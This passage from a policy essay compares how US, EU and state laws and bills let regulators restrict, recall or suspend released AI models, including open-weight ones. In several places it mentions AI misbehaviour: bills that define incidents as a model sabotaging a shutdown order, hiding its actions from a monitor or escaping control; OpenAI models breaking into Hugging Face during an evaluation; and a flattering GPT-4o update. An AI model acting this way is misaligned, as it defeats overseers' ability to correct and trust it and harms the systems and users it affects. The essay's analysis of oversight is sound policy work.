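The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this kind of ad hoc decision-making. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it at a closed meeting with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that only the companies attending would see the details, and that the White House had put no single official in charge. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards the government was using and why it had restricted Anthropic.

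Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that favour open models say these models increase competition and help defenders. But a developer can't recall an open model, so review before release matters more for open models than for a model like Fable 5.

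By September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller company has to guess at rules that a large company has read and can plan a release around. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

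The executive order also does not specify what happens if officials still have doubts after 30 days. Under the merger law of 1976, the agencies must at that point either act or let the merger proceed. The order's wording would allow an AI company to release its model, but OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. The framework may cover this case, but only the companies that have seen it would know.

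## What AI laws let a regulator stop, and what has been proposed

The AI laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois set out what a developer must do before and after releasing a model, but none requires official approval before the release of a general-purpose model. The laws differ most in what officials can do once people are using a model. The European Commission can seek the model's withdrawal, while the three states rely on disclosure and fines.

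### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as border control and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials estimated while preparing the act that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

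Before selling a high-risk system, a company must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. For most uses listed in Annex III, the company checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need a certificate from an independent assessor called a notified body. If the assessor refuses, the company cannot put the system on the market.

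The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, made the Commission's AI Office responsible for these outside assessments when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, but can take it back at once if they do it badly.

Once a system is on sale, national authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the AI Office can do the same for the systems it supervises. The Office must first send the company its preliminary findings. It can close a case by making the company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them or has supplied misleading information. If a company ignores an order, the Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with €20 billion a year in sales would pay up to €2.7 million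 a day, so unlike El Paso, it would lose money by delaying.

So far, regulators can use these powers to enforce little beyond the act's outright bans. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### Systems already on the market

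The postponement also enlarged an exemption. Under *Article 111* of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system put on the market before the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The cut-off was 2 August 2026, but it is now 16 months later for Annex III systems and 24 months later for Annex I systems, when their duties begin.

The exemption applies to a whole type of system. According to the EU's Omnibus, a company that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. For example, it could sell one copy in November 2027 and thousands more in 2029.

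The later cut-off exempts systems that companies launch during the delay. It also keeps older systems exempt if companies redesign them during the delay, because only changes after the cut-off end the exemption. Suppose each group had 1,000 types on the market in August 2026, companies launch 50 new types and redesign 2 percent of the older types each month, and no type leaves the market.

| | Annex III | Annex I |
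|---|---|---|
| New cut-off | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Types exempt on that date under the old cut-off | 724 | 616 |
| Types exempt on that date under the new cut-off | 1,800 | 2,200 |

The number of exempt Annex III types rises to about two and a half times what it would have been. Of the 1,076 extra types, 800 are new and 276 are older ones that would have lost their exemption through a redesign. For Annex I, the number more than triples. The inputs to these calculations are invented, and the real increase depends on how fast companies launch and redesign products. Companies also have a reason to rush a first sale before the deadline, which would raise the numbers.

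Lawmakers could have postponed the duties until December 2027 without moving the cut-off, so that systems launched during the delay would still have had to comply eventually. The argument for moving both dates is that a company launching a product in early 2027 can't build it to unfinished standards, but that is a reason to give the company more time and hardly justifies exempting the product permanently.

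The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a company that significantly redesigns an old system to make it safer becomes subject to all the duties. Article 111 has a better rule for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never redesigned. An automated welfare system would lose its exemption then, while a private employer's hiring software might keep it until its design changes significantly.

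### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread across the EU. Most of these developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties.

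The Code requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. The developer must write it before putting the model on the market and give it to the AI Office by the time of release. If the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to send the full one. The developer must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The Office can learn a good deal from these reports, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the Office's response before releasing the model.

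The European Commission's strongest power applies after a model is released. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

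Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares these commitments to settlements in EU competition law. Such promises worked badly in the mergers Elzinga studied, but a promise to block certain requests to a model is easier to test, if the AI Office has the staff to test it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission page written before that date, the AI Office said it planned to continue its technical discussions with developers, and if anything intensify them, using formal powers where discussion was not enough. Discussion is sensible when a company is willing to fix a problem, but the model stays on sale during the discussions.

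A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for the company with €20 billion in sales. If withdrawing the model would cost €2 billion, a single fine would cost the company less. It would probably obey anyway, to avoid further fines and a public dispute with a regulator it needs. But the daily charges available against AI systems are better suited to a company that is trying to delay.

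### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

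| Law | Before or at release | After release | Who can refuse or end a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance check, with an outside certificate for some | Monitoring and incident reports | Notified bodies can refuse a certificate, and authorities can order a withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and, under the Code, a model report | Incident reports and updated model reports | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
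| SB 53 | Framework and model report | Incident reports | No approval step |
| RAISE Act | Framework | Incident reports | No approval step |
| SB 315 | Framework | Incident reports and, from 2028, audits | No approval step |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they are doing so that officials can check it.

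This deals with Collingridge's problem of ignorance but not his problem of control. California will know more about frontier models in 2028 than it did in 2025, but by then more people will depend on them. A fine is also a weak substitute for a veto. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

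Companies do have to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, so a later reviewer has specific conditions to look for. But OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can rewrite the framework.

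Ziosi expects SB 53 to be a first step and notes that many governments will want assurance about safety tests before allowing a model to be deployed. California could add such a condition later, unless Congress prevents it.

### Approvals that expire

One way to strengthen late review is to make every approval temporary. If approvals lasted a year, the operator would have to show each year that the system was still safe, and the system would stop if the regulator did not renew its approval. Under this rule, the hospital program would have stopped because the committee could not agree in September.

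If a regulator had approved GPT-4o for one year when OpenAI released it in May 2024, the approval would have come up for renewal a few weeks after the flattering update. The regulator could have required a test for flattery before renewing it, but would still have faced millions of users who did not want to lose the model.

With expiry, an operator can also lose its approval just because the regulator is slow. In the worked example, a system with a 0.3 chance of being harmful is worth 90 − 270 × 0.3 = 9 to society if it keeps running after the first tenth. If its approval lapses because the regulator is short of staff, and society loses another 150 from the withdrawal itself, society is 159 worse off. A regulator in that position will be tempted to renew everything. Expiry therefore suits systems whose withdrawal does little damage. For others, a lapse could halt new sign-ups or return users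 to an earlier version, which would do less damage than full withdrawal.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains a requirement that looks similar. Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every year. But the statement covers only details such as addresses, owners and contacts, so it would give the government no ground for refusing an unsafe model.

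### Plans for restricting a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers prepare responses for a released model in case tests before release miss something. The proposal draws on cybersecurity, where companies prepare for an attack before it happens. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, disable a feature, forbid a particular use or shut the model down.

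The developer would prepare these measures, watch for problems, use the appropriate measure when one arose, and then repair the fault and learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues also advised developers to keep control of access to their models and to warn business customers that restrictions might come.

This mainly reduces the loss from withdrawal. Suppose one feature of a model is dangerous and accounts for a tenth of its use. If shutting down the model would cause a loss of 150, and the loss is proportional to use, disabling the feature would cause a loss of about 15. In the worked example, that would lower the chance of harm at which a late reviewer should act from 0.89 to about 0.39 (105 ÷ 270). Users would also lose less if they could move their work to a tested backup.

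A plan like this doesn't determine who must use it. A developer with excellent controls can still decide that the evidence is too weak to act on, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add a decision made outside the company. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July, with one Democratic and one Republican sponsor. It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which includes slowing a model and moving its users to an earlier version.

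The Secretary could order a company to use these controls after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court. If it disobeyed the order, it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

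The order has no expiry date, so the model stays restricted during any delay. But the Secretary can't issue the order until an incident has happened. The bill's detailed rules may cover a "credible risk", but the Secretary's power to give orders does not. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a company in that position might argue that the bill didn't apply, even though the systems attacked were real.

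The bill requires the controls but does not expressly require drills. A yearly drill in which a company had to move some of its users to an older model within an hour would reveal delays like OpenAI's in September 2026 before they mattered in an emergency.

### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a broader draft in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to that draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

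An order under the bill would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
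4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
5. The Secretary publishes final orders, with sensitive details removed. The developer can then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.

This would give the government a clear legal power to stop a released model, which it may have lacked when it acted against Fable 5. The order temporarily reverses the default, since the model stays restricted while the two sides argue. But unlike California's officials in the Cruise case, the Secretary has to keep justifying the restriction, and the model can return if an order lapses.

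The bill's protections against misuse are weakest while an order is provisional. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the Secretary would not have to publish it, though Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a published order or any lawsuit except a constitutional one. Requiring the Secretary to publish a short statement of reasons within a week would fix much of this problem, and the statement could omit sensitive details.

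The standard is also very high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or similar crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The flattering GPT-4o update would have fallen far short of this standard. A high threshold is reasonable for such a drastic power, but it leaves ordinary and widely spread harm to other laws.

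Outside assessors could help the Secretary find the evidence. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to examine their safety work. The assessor would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hold back bad news. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Both the assessor's work and the Secretary's orders would cover models that only the developer's staff use.

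The assessor could not stop a model. States could not make up for this, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and from requiring approval before release where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Developers would find one set of rules easier to follow, but Congress would be ruling out approval before release without having tried it.

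### Delay, capture and political abuse

The most common objection to stronger powers is that they would delay useful models. This objection applies most to expiring approvals, because every operator would have to return to the regulator, including those with harmless systems. The two bills would interrupt only models that officials had singled out. They could still do serious damage if an official mistook a minor fault for a catastrophe, so the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a single use or group of users.

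Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, also notes that AI rules may be obsolete before they leave committee. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a dangerous model could fall outside the law. A threshold based partly on what a model can do in tests would last longer, although a developer would then have to test the model to learn whether the law applied.

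Liu suggests starting with voluntary standards and making them binding through government purchasing. The government did this with its 2014 cybersecurity framework, which became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 and spread to their contractors. A government doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy an unsafe model. Refusing protects its own offices and puts some pressure on the seller, but everyone else can keep using the model.

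Large companies could also end up shaping the rules and the reviewers. Complicated requirements favour companies with many lawyers. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by limiting outside assessment to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But few companies are that large, and each would choose and pay its own assessor. An assessor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one and lost its business.

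To counter this, the bill makes an assessor liable to lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. It also gives assessors immunity from most lawsuits, so they risk less by being candid but also have less reason to be careful. Assessors would be more independent if the government assigned them and collected the fees, since a company could not replace a strict one.

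Political abuse is harder to prevent, because an emergency power has to be quick. The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. But it fears an administration could secretly demand control over what a model tells people in return for permission to release the model. So it wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction.

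The FRONTIER Act would meet some of these demands. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger had passed. That would make it harder to extract promises about unrelated future models, as the Commerce Department did before Fable 5 returned. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

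That restriction depends on the reason officials give, so a later administration could rely on export law again by describing its concern as the transfer of technology to foreigners. The Secretary, a political appointee, could also issue an order even if the department's AI security official disagreed. Congress could require the security official's written agreement for any order lasting more than a few days, and forbid officials to restrict a model because of opinions in its output.

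### Models that nobody can recall

All these powers depend on somebody controlling the model, and nobody does once its developer has published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their proposal because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. If 10,000 people download a model and 99 percent of them obey an order to delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can put it back online.

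The bills would only partly cover these models. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer their models through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a company that only published free files could fall outside it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified copies of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the files could keep using them. The European Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit.

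The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial change to the model if publishing them calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report on the risks by the time it published the weights, even if the model had been available as a hosted service for months. That is the right time for a further review, but the bill requires only a report. If publication is irreversible, the developer should have to wait for a regulator's decision before publishing.

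A long wait under such a rule would hurt researchers, who use open models to study how AI works, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. A regulator could approve a model quickly if tests showed that it added little to the abilities of models already in circulation, and keep the longer review for the rest. During that review, the developer could offer the model from its own servers for, say, six months, and could still repair or withdraw it.
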